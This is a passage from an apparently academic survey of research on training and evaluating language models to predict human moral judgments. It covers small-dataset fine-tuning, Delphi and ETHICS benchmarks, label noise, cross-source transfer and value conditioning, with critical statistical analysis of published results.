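Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI made an influential early claim for small datasets in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They tried to change how GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects. They chose eight topics, described the behaviour they wanted on each, and had a professional writer answer 80 questions in line with those descriptions. Each answer was 40 to 340 words long. Seventy questions were about broad subjects such as history, science and government policy. Only ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed subjects on which the model had done badly.

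They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on these 80 answers and asked them new questions about the eight topics. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the intended position. The fine-tuned models scored higher on every topic, and the effect was largest in the largest models. Control models fine-tuned on passages from books and Wikipedia produced less toxic text than the original models but more than the ones trained on the 80 answers, so training on well-written text explained some, but not all, of the reduction in toxicity.

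PALMS showed that a few examples can shift a large model's behaviour well beyond the exact questions they contain. It is much weaker evidence about predicting verdicts, because the raters compared generated text with positions that Solaiman and Dennison had chosen, and nobody asked the models how a population would judge a described act. The test questions also covered the same eight topics the team had picked at the start, and the team had already revised the training set once after weak results on a validation set. The changes were less orderly outside the direct questions. Among the words the models most often attached to social groups, some slurs and insults disappeared, but new stereotypes took their place.

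Recent work goes further and dispenses with human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It gives a pretrained model a pile of unlabelled scenarios and searches for the set of verdicts that fits together best in the model's own estimation. Roughly, it tries to maximise

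Σᵢ log *p*(*jᵢ* | *sᵢ*, all the other scenarios with their current labels) − a penalty for contradictions.

A set of labels scores higher when the model can easily predict each label from the others, and loses points for contradictions, such as implying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The search starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly proposes a label for one scenario, resolves any contradiction, and keeps the change if the score improves. Occasionally it keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

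Alizadeh and colleagues tried this on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank, the resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model, which was as good as or better than fine-tuning on human labels. On the commonsense items from ETHICS, the method raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B, compared with simply asking the same models.

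These results are impressive for a method that uses no human verdicts, but how they compare with training on human labels depends on the number of labels. Delphi scored 98.0% on the Norm Bank's yes-or-no items after training on about 400,000 of them. An accuracy in the eighties means several times as many errors. The models differ, and part of Delphi's advantage probably comes from learning quirks of the collection, such as how the team reversed its statements. Still, a small human-labelled set seems to add little to what these models can do without one, while a very large set adds a good deal on the kind of question it contains. Both benchmarks had also been public for years before 2026, so some of their answers may have been in the models' pretraining text.

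A model's verdicts can also be coherent without being accurate. They could fit together perfectly because the model has sorted acts by whether they are polite, or legal, instead of by whether people think them wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests the two separately. It measures consistency by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the options are reordered, and validity by checking whether the verdict stays the same when a user gives a slanted account and whether it matches a reference answer. Training models to reward their own moral arguments made them more decisive and, according to the paper, easier to sway.

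### Drawing out what pretraining stored

These results fit the earlier suggestion in ETHICS that a small labelled set mostly shows a model which parts of its existing knowledge the question is about. The 1,400 examples in the smallest Delphi experiment cannot have covered most of the subjects in the test set, yet accuracy was 86.9%. Ten targeted answers changed GPT-3's behaviour across eight topics. The models in the coherence experiments had no labels to learn from.

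Larger models also tend to be closer to human moral preferences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far 75 model configurations were from those preferences. The distance was roughly proportional to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is the number of parameters, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger. However, size explained only half of the variation, and larger models usually differ from smaller ones in their training data as well.

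The knowledge a model gains from pretraining could be fairly shallow, though. Words like "steal", "cruel" and "help" carry strong associations, and a model could get many short items right by combining them, without understanding why people object to anything. On familiar items, this is hard to distinguish from moral knowledge. The difference shows up when a pleasant phrase describes a bad act, or when the relevant fact is stated in neutral words, as in "I left two side effects out of the drug trial report".

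Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning works in roughly this shallow way. In a preliminary case study, they trained BERT, an older, smaller language model, to identify which broad moral concern a situation involves, such as fairness, loyalty or authority. They increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples in steps of 2,000. Accuracy did not improve on one dataset and improved only slightly on another. On a comparison task, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy kept rising until it was close to 100%.

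They explain this by a mismatch between wording and moral meaning. In one of their datasets, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labeled "authority", although they have almost nothing in common as texts. A model that compares wording can apply the label to a new situation only if its training data includes a similar one with that label, so more examples help little unless they resemble the test cases.

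The curve may also be flat because the labels are hard for anyone to predict. Many readers would put the birthday party under care or fairness. If two people often choose different categories, accuracy stops rising at the level of their agreement, however much data the model gets. Liu and colleagues think difficulty is not the main cause, because BERT reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training examples in some versions of the task. But a network of that size can memorise arbitrary labels, so a high training score doesn't show that the labels followed a learnable pattern.

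The main experiments used two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and included predicting verdicts. To test the similarity account, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples. For each test situation, they ranked a sample of training situations by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representation of the test situation, giving less weight to training examples that the model had fitted badly. They then checked whether, for the test situation, the model gave the verdicts from the more similar half of the sample a higher probability than those from the less similar half. It did so for at least 97% of test situations.

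This shows a very strong link between similarity and prediction, but the similarity is of internal representations, which may reflect meaning as well as wording. A model that understood cruelty perfectly would presumably represent cruel acts alike and give them similar verdicts, so it would show the same link. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether models generalise by wording alone, as Schröder and colleagues claim. The Delphi curve is also evidence that the flat result doesn't apply to verdicts in general. Much of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry, one of the two collections Liu and colleagues used, and more data did improve the prediction of verdicts there. Naming the moral concern behind an act is a different and apparently harder task.

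If fine-tuning mainly draws out stored knowledge, it should do worst on cases that pretraining covered poorly. Alizadeh and colleagues say their method works only when the concept is already prominent in the pretrained model. Their weakest results were on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, where accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49% to 60% for Mistral-7B. They attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences across people. That may be part of the reason, but one of their sample items asks whether a game of hide and seek was more pleasant because the narrator's little brother giggled or because he then took a nap, and it is hard to know what the average American would say. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also disputed 19% of the labels in this part of ETHICS. The low scores could therefore come from missing knowledge or from unpredictable answers.

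Delphi correctly treated a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where, as Jiang and colleagues point out, people consider it unclean. If a model hasn't already learned a fact about a custom or subject, neither a handful of labels nor 1.7 million from mostly American workers will supply it unless they include examples of that custom or subject.

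### Missing topics

Some failures result from sampling alone. If one in 2,000 moral situations in a source concerns falsified research, a random training set of 1,400 examples will contain 0.7 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/2000)^1400, or about 50%. The full Delphi training set would contain almost 700. Getting every such case wrong would lower a model's held-out accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, so the gap would be hard to detect from that score.

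Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi before and after adding training data. They made 8,094 statements by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi failed to affirm the right. Before the addition, the error rate was 1.3% overall but 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or social class. They then collected verdicts on 78,131 questions that members of the public had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and added these to the training data. The overall error rate fell by nearly half, to 0.7%, while held-out accuracy on the Norm Bank's own two-way task went from 93.5% to 93.4%.

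Models that detect moral concerns in social media posts can also do worse on sources they weren't trained on. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned BERT model's F1 score for detecting appeals to authority was 0.59 when it had trained on posts from the same source as the test posts and 0.50 when it had not.

### Accidental word cues

A small training set also contains more coincidences. Suppose half of 200 scenarios are labelled "wrong" and a morally irrelevant word appears in six of the 200. The chance that all six have the same label is about 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. If 300 irrelevant words each appear in six scenarios, about nine will predict the label perfectly by luck, and training will tend to reward the model for using them. With 20,000 scenarios, each word would appear about 600 times, and it would be practically impossible for one to predict the label perfectly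 by luck.

More data does not stop models from learning shortcuts from the way workers write examples, because the same patterns recur in a set of any size. In the hate-speech experiment, T5-11B scored 86.7 on posts like its 100 training examples and 49.9 on round 3, but the experiment doesn't show whether word cues or unfamiliar content caused the drop.

Models also pick up irrelevant cues in pretraining. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* reports that adding irrelevant text with a negative tone to a case made Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, 7.1% more likely to answer that everyone involved was at fault. Neutral additions had a smaller effect. Since nobody had fine-tuned the model on these cases, the bias must have come from its earlier training, and fine-tuning on a few hundred labels may not remove it.

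### Few annotators and noisy labels

The experiments above do not vary the number of people who judge each scenario, but arithmetic gives a rough idea of its effect. Suppose 70% of a population would call an act wrong. If one randomly chosen person labels the act, the label has a 30% chance of being the minority view. The table gives this chance for majority votes among larger panels.

| Share of people who hold the majority view | One annotator | Three annotators | Five annotators |
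| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 55% | 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% |

Voting works well for acts that nearly everyone judges alike but does little for contested ones. Discarding items without a strong consensus still leaves many contested ones in the training set. Under the ETHICS rule, which keeps an item if at least four of five workers agree, an act that divides people 70 to 30 has a 56% chance of being kept, and the model then learns from it as though it were clear-cut. The problem is worse than this calculation suggests when the same few workers label many items, because their personal views then recur throughout the set.

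Random label errors increase the number of examples a model needs. If people condemn acts with some feature more often than acts without it, flipping a share η of the labels at random multiplies the gap between the two rates by 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the training set must be about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as large. That is 1.6 times for 10% noise, 2.6 times for 19% and 6.3 times for 30%. A large training set can still have enough examples, but 500 labels with 30% noise carry about as much information as 80 clean ones. If the errors are systematic, for instance because the workers misread a certain idiom, more labels from the same workers reinforce the mistake.

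Using a model to produce the labels can add both sorts of error. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged three collections into one with 421,662 samples and trained models to fill in missing labels. The model they chose to rate moral concerns on a five-point scale matched the human rating exactly only 54% of the time, though it was within one point 96% of the time. Their other model, which supplied verdicts under different ethical theories, did worst on commonsense morality, with an F1 score of 0.79 compared with 0.91 overall. Its confidence was also least reliable there, differing from its accuracy by about 11 points on average. Zeng and Mai acknowledge that these predictions may have added noise to the dataset.

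### Variation between training runs

The same training procedure can produce different models because fine-tuning usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new part of the network. When the training set is small, the choice of examples adds further variation. In the falsified-research example, half of all random samples of 1,400 would include no relevant cases, so two models with the same held-out score could differ completely on that subject.

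Published comparisons often can't separate a real effect from chance differences between training runs. Zeng and Mai fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mixtures of moral and general data and tested whether its choices agreed with the values it professed. The F1 score was 0.849 with no moral data, 0.852 when moral data made up 10% of the mixture and 0.838 at 70%. They trained each version once and warn that the results are not conclusive. A gain of 0.003 from a single run is too small to show that the moral data helped. To find out, they would need to train the model several times at each setting, with different random seeds, and check whether the scores differ more between settings than within them.

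## Training on one collection of scenarios and testing on another

Training a model on one collection of scenarios and testing it on a collection from a different source is a more demanding check than a held-out test. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer when the model gets no training on the new collection. Two collections usually differ in several ways at once, so these experiments are better at showing how much accuracy a model loses than why.

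### From a comic strip to other stories

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) built a dataset from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Each strip puts two characters in the same everyday situation, where Gallant behaves properly and Goofus doesn't. The researchers took the text of strips from 1995 to 2017 and labelled everything Gallant did "normative", meaning in line with social norms, and everything Goofus did "non-normative". They replaced the names with pronouns so that a model couldn't infer the labels from them. This gave them 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing.

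The researchers fine-tuned BERT and a similar language model, XLNet, and trained two older kinds of network for comparison. BERT classified 90.8% of the held-out sentences correctly, XLNet 84.6% and the better of the older networks 75.4%. Twenty people who did the same task matched the comic's labels only 81.8% of the time. They surely understood manners better than BERT did, so BERT's lead probably came from learning how this particular strip sorts behaviour. The people were also asked whether the behaviour would be surprising, which isn't quite the distinction the strip makes.

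Frazier and colleagues took new material from *Plotto*, a 1920s manual of ready-made plots for fiction writers, and from fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. In one *Plotto* plot, a character deep in debt forges a friend's name on a note. Five paid workers labelled each item, and the researchers kept 555 plots on which at least four workers agreed and 445 science-fiction events on which all five agreed. They tested the comic-trained models on both collections, then trained them further on labels from each and tested them again.

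| Test collection | Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot MCC | Accuracy after further training | MCC after further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Plotto* | BERT | 74.1% | 0.338 | 83.8% | 0.544 |
| *Plotto* | XLNet | 54.3% | 0.307 | 83.8% | 0.552 |
| Science fiction | BERT | 65.0% | 0.381 | 87.4% | 0.747 |
| Science fiction | XLNet | 73.1% | 0.427 | 83.9% | 0.658 |

### What a constant guess would have scored

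The paper doesn't state the majority-class rates of the two new collections, but its other figures imply them. Let π be the share of *Plotto* items with the label that precision and recall refer to. BERT's recall was 0.535, so it found 0.535π of them and missed 0.465π. Its precision was 0.494, so for every 494 times it gave the label correctly, it gave it wrongly 506 times. The wrong uses therefore come to 0.535π × 0.506/0.494, or 0.548π. Adding the two kinds of error gives

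0.465π + 0.548π = 1.013π.

BERT's accuracy of 74.1% means it mislabeled 25.9% of the plots, so π is about 25.6%. The other label covers 74.4%, and a model that always chose it would score slightly higher than BERT. Even if the test used all 555 plots, Hoeffding's margin would be 5.8 points, so the test can't distinguish the two scores. For science fiction, the same calculation gives a majority-class rate of 62.8%, which BERT beat by 2.2 points. XLNet's precision and recall imply the same rates.

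Frazier and colleagues concluded that their best models reach high accuracy on unrelated stories. XLNet's result on science fiction gives this some support, since it beat a constant guess by about 10 points, but on *Plotto* it scored 20 points below one. BERT had higher zero-shot accuracy than XLNet on *Plotto* and lower accuracy on science fiction, and nobody could have known which model to use without labels from the new collection.

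The models' MCCs were still above 0, the score for a constant guess, so some of what they had learned carried over. Per 1,000 science-fiction events, 628 had the more common label, but BERT gave that label to only about 386 and was right about 332 of them. Most of its errors were the other 296 events with that label, which it missed. Goofus and Gallant appear about equally often in the comic, so training had given BERT no reason to expect one label to be more common. On *Plotto*, XLNet gave the rarer label to about two-thirds of the plots, although only a quarter had it. Some of this loss should be easy to repair. A researcher could label a few dozen scenarios from the new collection to detect the imbalance, then change how confident the model must be before it gives each label.

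Accuracy can be badly misleading here. After further training on *Plotto*, one of the older networks reached 74.8% accuracy, higher than BERT's zero-shot accuracy, but its MCC was only 0.103 because it had learned little beyond which label was more common.

Further training on the new collections helped BERT and XLNet a great deal, even though each collection contains only a few hundred labels. On *Plotto*, BERT improved mainly because it made fewer mistakes when assigning the rarer label. Its precision on that label rose from 0.494 to 0.75, but it still found only 54.9% of the plots with that label. Frazier and colleagues did not train a model on the new labels alone, so it's unclear how much training on the comic contributed to the final scores.

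The labels also meant different things in each collection. The comic's labels reflect what its makers considered proper. The *Plotto* workers considered whether behaviour was surprising, and the science-fiction workers judged events by the norms of the fictional world. A perfect model of the comic's standards would therefore have made some errors on the new collections. In Ben-David's bound, the joint error λ was probably well above zero.

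### The hard test in ETHICS

A drop in accuracy between two tests can also come from how researchers chose the test items. ETHICS has a standard test and a hard test for each of its five parts, and the models that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned did much worse on the hard ones.

| Model | Commonsense, standard | Commonsense, hard | Average of five parts, standard | Average of five parts, hard |
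| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Word averaging | 62.9% | 44.0% | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 56.1% | 27.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-3 (prompted) | 73.3% | 66.0% | 39.3% | 32.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the hard items by adversarial filtering. They fine-tuned small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 80% of the examples and recorded each model's loss on every item in the other 20%. The loss is the same −log *p*(*j* | *s*) that fine-tuning reduces, so it is highest for confident mistakes. They did this five times with different splits and averaged the two models' losses. The items with the highest average loss became the hard test. A sample of the rest became the standard test, after another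 round of checks that workers agreed on the labels.

This procedure guarantees a drop in accuracy for models like those that did the filtering. Suppose a single model did the filtering and got 88% of the 21,759 commonsense items right, making about 2,611 errors. With two possible verdicts, every error has a higher loss than every correct answer, so a hard test made of the 3,964 items with the highest loss would contain all of those errors. The model would score only 34% on it, even with no change in topic, narrator or population.

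The results fit this account. On the commonsense part, BERT-base, a close relative of one of the filtering models, lost 37.8 points. GPT-3, which belongs to a different family and was not fine-tuned, lost 7.3 points and scored higher than every fine-tuned model. GPT-3 lost less partly because it started from a lower score, but the reversal suggests that much of RoBERTa-large's lead on the standard test came from cues that its smaller relative also used.

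Some of those cues may have been associations of individual words. Word averaging, a simple method that averages numerical representations of the words in a scenario and ignores their order, scored 62.9% on the standard test and 44.0% on the hard one. On the hard items, then, word associations pointed to the wrong verdict more often than the right one. This makes the hard test useful for measuring how well a model performs when word associations are misleading. It doesn't measure performance on out-of-distribution cases, because its items come from the same workers and the same Reddit forum as the training data. It also probably contains a disproportionate number of wrong labels, since a model that judges a mislabelled item correctly gets a high loss on it.

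Later general-purpose models did far better. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) tested GPT-4 on samples of 50 to 100 items from the hard tests. GPT-4 scored 86% on commonsense morality, while the paper lists 59% for ALBERT-xxlarge and 69% for Delphi. On the strictly scored groups, it scored 86% for justice and 76% for deontology, compared with 38.2% and 37.2% for ALBERT-xxlarge. It also scored 88% on virtue ethics, but on an easier task, choosing which of five traits fitted a scenario.

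GPT-4's justice score depended on the solved training examples in its prompt. It got 70% of the groups right with no examples, 77% with 50 random ones, and 86% when Rodionov and colleagues used software to find the 50 examples most similar in meaning to each question. A user with an unfamiliar question wouldn't have such similar examples, so 70% to 77% is a better guide to GPT-4's accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

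GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. On short stories, it matched 95% of the verdicts when asked whether the narrator's actions were ethically acceptable, but only 78% when asked whether the narrator did the right thing. On the long Reddit stories, it matched 78% when asked whether the narrator did the right thing and 60% when asked the forum's own question, whether the narrator was an "asshole". The combined figure of 86% uses the better wording for each kind of story. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 14 to 19 points for samples of this size, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but GPT-4's lead over the fine-tuned models of 2020 is too large to be due to chance.

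GPT-4 is old, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. Even the small Mistral-7B reached 96% on commonsense items in experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues. Scores this high make the dataset of little use for comparing good models. Rodionov and colleagues concluded that researchers can stop debating whether AI can learn to predict human moral judgments and turn to practical projects. Their conclusion looks right for clear-cut everyday cases, but all their evidence comes from one dataset, which its makers had filtered for consensus.

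### Learning how context changes a verdict

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a system called COMETH to predict how people's moral judgments of the same act change with the circumstances. They wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions, partly with GPT-4's help, and recruited 101 participants, mostly Spanish and French. Each participant answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" for 50 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 judgments.

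COMETH handles each action separately. It begins by grouping scenarios on which people's answers split in a similar way. If *R*(*r*) is the share of people who gave answer *r* to a new scenario and *C*(*r*) is the share in an existing group, the system measures the mismatch as

*D* = Σᵣ *R*(*r*) log(*R*(*r*)/*C*(*r*)).

The scenario joins the closest group if *D* is below 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one. A language model then lists features that scenarios in a group share, such as explicit consent in some of the euthanasia cases, and checks every scenario for each feature. The system learns how strongly each feature indicates each group. To predict the verdict on a new scenario, it uses the features to choose a group and gives that group's most common answer.

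Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the same language models when prompted directly, but their detailed results show a smaller gain. Two of the three models often failed to give a permitted answer when prompted directly, which makes the comparison less clear. The third, Qwen3-Next-80B, always answered in the required form. The table shows Qwen3-Next-80B's published results, averaged over the prompts the team tried.

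| Action | Qwen prompted directly | COMETH using Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Joining an illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did much better on three actions and worse on the other three. On euthanasia, Qwen alone did worse than random guessing among three answers, which suggests that its default verdict differed from these participants' view. The researchers held out only two of the 50 euthanasia scenarios at a time, so COMETH had 48 labelled ones to learn from, enough to learn whether a group mostly supports or mostly condemns an act. If nearly everyone supported killing to protect someone in all 50 scenarios, a system could reach 91% by always answering "support". Morlat and colleagues don't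 compare their results with a majority-class rate for each action, so it is unclear how much COMETH learned about context.

The experiment also doesn't test predictions about actions missing from the training data, because every held-out scenario shared its action with 48 other scenarios. The held-out scenarios weren't completely new to the system either, because the language model appears to have created its features from groups of scenarios that already included them.

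### Following an assigned value is a different task

Several recent experiments measure whether a model can act on a value or moral theory that a researcher has chosen, which is a different task from predicting people's moral judgments. A model told to put privacy first has to find the option that best protects privacy, and it could do that perfectly without being able to predict whether anyone would approve. These experiments bear only indirectly on moral prediction, but they do show how far training on one kind of moral material carries over to another.

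In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) used AI models to create 8,707 household scenes in which a robot must choose between actions that serve different values. In one, the robot can clean up water on the hallway floor or try to comfort a woman crouching against the wall in tears. The AI models also produced the images and candidate actions, and labelled each action with the value it served. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, to choose the action that fitted a named value.

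Accuracy on held-out household scenes rose from 31.7% to 78.0%. Nearly all the improvement came from scenes where the named value conflicted with the model's default choice. On ValuePortrait, a text-only benchmark in which the model had to choose the reply to a query that best expressed a named value, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.5%, about an eighth of the gain on household scenes. In another outside test, the model rated how well statements described it, and the researchers measured whether naming a value moved its ratings in the direction typical of people who hold that value. This score rose from 0.215 to 0.281.

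The training carried over, but weakly. The outside tests had no images, used a different list of values and used human data to link each item to a value, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The gain on household scenes may also be inflated. Language models wrote each candidate action to express a particular value, so Qwen could have learned the phrases those models tend to use for "privacy" or "safety". That would help on held-out scenes whose actions came from the same models, but hardly at all elsewhere.

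Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained models on survey answers and tested them on moral conflicts. They wrote 594 descriptions of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and conformity. They turned these into 16,000 survey questions asking a model to rate each description from 1 to 6. To weaken one value, they fine-tuned the model to rate that value's descriptions 1 and keep its usual ratings for the other nine values. On survey questions it hadn't seen, the model's ratings for the weakened value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while its other ratings moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

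The team then gave the models posts from the same Reddit forum that supplied the long ETHICS items. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict that someone who cared little about that value would favour. For example, a narrator who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that cares less about security should be more inclined to say that the narrator was wrong. Nie and colleagues measured the shift as

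gain = Σ *w* × (probability after training − probability before),

where the sum covers the three possible verdicts, and *w* is 1 for the expected verdict, −1 for its opposite and 0.5 for the remaining one. The average gain was 18.5% for Qwen3-8B, 10.6% for LLaMA3.1-8B and 5.1% for Falcon3-7B. These figures look bigger than they are, because probability that moves from the opposite verdict to the expected one counts twice. Moving 9.3 percentage points would produce Qwen's gain, and 2.5 points would produce Falcon's.

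The models had learned to give conformity low ratings in surveys, but this did not carry over to Reddit posts, where all three models' verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of their descriptions of conformity were about following rules and showing restraint, while those of most other values were about doing things. When they rewrote the conformity descriptions in more active language, the average gain rose to between 2.0% and 3.6% for all three models. Rewriting other values in the language of restraint had the opposite effect. For universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, Qwen's gain fell from 14.6% to −11.8%.

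This is good evidence that transfer can depend on how the training examples are phrased, even when the value stays the same. A test on held-out survey items would not have revealed the problem. The study does not show whether the models became better or worse at predicting what Reddit's voters would say, because it scored them against the direction GPT-4o assigned.

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, report much stronger generalisation, but on a much easier test. They had Claude Sonnet 4 choose between two actions in each of 680 difficult scenarios, once under each of three moral theories: utilitarianism (the action with the best outcome), deontology (the action that respects one's duties) and virtue ethics (what a person of good character would do). In one scenario, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude chose killing under utilitarianism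 and refusing under the other two.

An and Du kept the 171 scenarios on which the theories disagreed. For each theory, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on 119 of these scenarios and tested each copy on 50 others. Training gave 3 points for choosing the theory's action and up to 2 for using words associated with the theory. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics score did not improve from its starting value of 0.586.

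The 50 test scenarios came from the same dataset as the training examples, and Claude had labelled both, so this was a held-out test, although An and Du call the scenarios out-of-distribution because the model hadn't been trained on them. They also reported the best score that each model reached on these scenarios at any point in training. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through and then fell, so the reported score might have been lower if they had chosen the stopping point without using the test scenarios.

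A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian action 96.4% of the time. The formula is

score for theory *f* = e^(*s_f*/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all three theories),

where *s_f* is roughly the share of the theory's choices that the model made and τ is a constant. The three scores always add up to 1, and a small τ turns modest differences between the shares into large differences between the scores. Since no two shares can differ by more than 1, the published utilitarian result is possible only if τ is below about 0.24. The starting scores of 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for utilitarianism then reflect shares that differed by at most 0.25. With only two actions to choose from, the utilitarian model might also have learned something simpler than utilitarianism, such as picking whichever action breaks a common rule.

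### Training a model to ignore the source

Further training on the new source worked well for the comic-strip models, but it requires new labels. Domain-adversarial training is meant to improve transfer without new labels by discouraging the model from relying on features peculiar to one source. In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues used it in models that detect which moral values a social media post expresses, such as care, loyalty or fairness. This task differs from predicting a verdict on someone's conduct, but it raises the same problem of moving between sources. Their data consisted of 20,628 posts from Twitter, 13,995 from Reddit and 1,509 from Facebook, all labelled by people.

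The method uses BERT to turn a post into a list of numbers *e*, and a matrix *W* to convert this into another list, *h* = *We*. One classifier uses *h* to predict whether the post expresses a given value, and another uses it to predict which platform the post came from. Training improves both classifiers, but it also adjusts *W* and BERT to make the platform harder to predict. If this succeeds, *h* keeps the information useful for detecting the value and loses the information that identifies the platform. Two penalties keep *h* from differing too much from *e*. One grows as *W* moves away from the identity matrix, which would leave *e* unchanged, and the other grows as *e* becomes harder to reconstruct from *h*.

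This amounts to shrinking the distance term in Ben-David's bound. It could also discard information that is useful on both sources, as such training did in image recognition.

| Model | Macro F1, mixed posts from all three platforms | Macro F1, Facebook posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MoralBERT | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| MoralBERT with adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 0.62 | 0.57 |

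For the mixed test, the MoralBERT models trained on posts from all three platforms. For the Facebook test, they trained only on Twitter and Reddit, and their scores fell by 0.18 to 0.20. Some of that fall may be due to the Facebook posts themselves. They are all about vaccination, and the people who labelled them agreed only modestly (Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned on any of the platforms, scored 0.05 lower on Facebook than on the mixed posts. If that gap reflects how much harder the Facebook posts are, about three-quarters of MoralBERT's fall came from the change of source.

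Adversarial training recovered 0.04 of the loss on Facebook, not quite enough to match GPT-4. Some scores for individual values changed by much more than this average, in both directions. The score for detecting fairness rose from 0.43 to 0.55 and the score for betrayal from 0.42 to 0.53, but the score for cheating fell from 0.52 to 0.42. In a separate experiment on posts about oppression, with models trained only on Twitter, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30. Preniqi and colleagues estimated their margins of error by resampling the test posts, which doesn't capture differences between training runs, so some of these changes may be chance. They describe the overall improvement as marginal. Someone who used the method on a new platform would still need labelled posts from it to find out which values the model had become better or worse at detecting.

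## When every training example is told in the first person

The commonsense items in ETHICS are all first-person scenarios. This format is practical because a worker can write "I kept the wallet I found on the bus" in seconds, and it is clear whose act the label refers to. Lourie and colleagues took *SCRUPLES* from a forum where people describe their own conduct, partly because fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people actually meet, and because scenarios written by paid workers often contain accidental patterns that make models brittle. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, also wrote their survey from the actor's point of view. In one scenario the model is a driver approaching a pedestrian, and the options begin "I slow down" and "I accelerate". They wanted their scenarios to resemble situations in which people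 ask a language model for advice.

A collection like this includes few examples of some common kinds of case, such as a bystander who films a fight and doesn't call for help, or a hospital that stops treating patients who owe it money. It also includes few cases like three engineers who each sign a safety form because they assume one of the others has checked it, a manager who drafts a cruel email but hasn't sent it, or a program that deletes a customer's records without asking. Workers could write some of these in the first person, but someone asked to write a sentence about a wrong act will mostly think of one person doing one thing.

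Some training data is broader. *SCRUPLES* includes posts about things the author is only considering, and its voters can blame someone other than the author. In Lourie and colleagues' development set, 54.4% of votes blamed the other party and 29.8% blamed the author. Delphi was trained on many phrases with no narrator, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The restriction is strictest for a model trained only on the commonsense part of ETHICS.

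### One wallet, three accounts

A change of narrator usually changes more than the pronoun. Here is the wallet story as three people might tell it.

| Told by | Account | What only this account includes | Who "I" is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The finder | "I found a wallet on the bus with $40 in it. I was behind on my rent, so I kept it." | The motive | The person to be judged |
| The owner | "I left my wallet on the bus and somebody kept it. I had to borrow money for food that week." | The harm | The person who was wronged |
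| A passenger | "A woman on the bus picked up a wallet from an empty seat, looked inside and put it in her bag." | How the act looked | Nobody |

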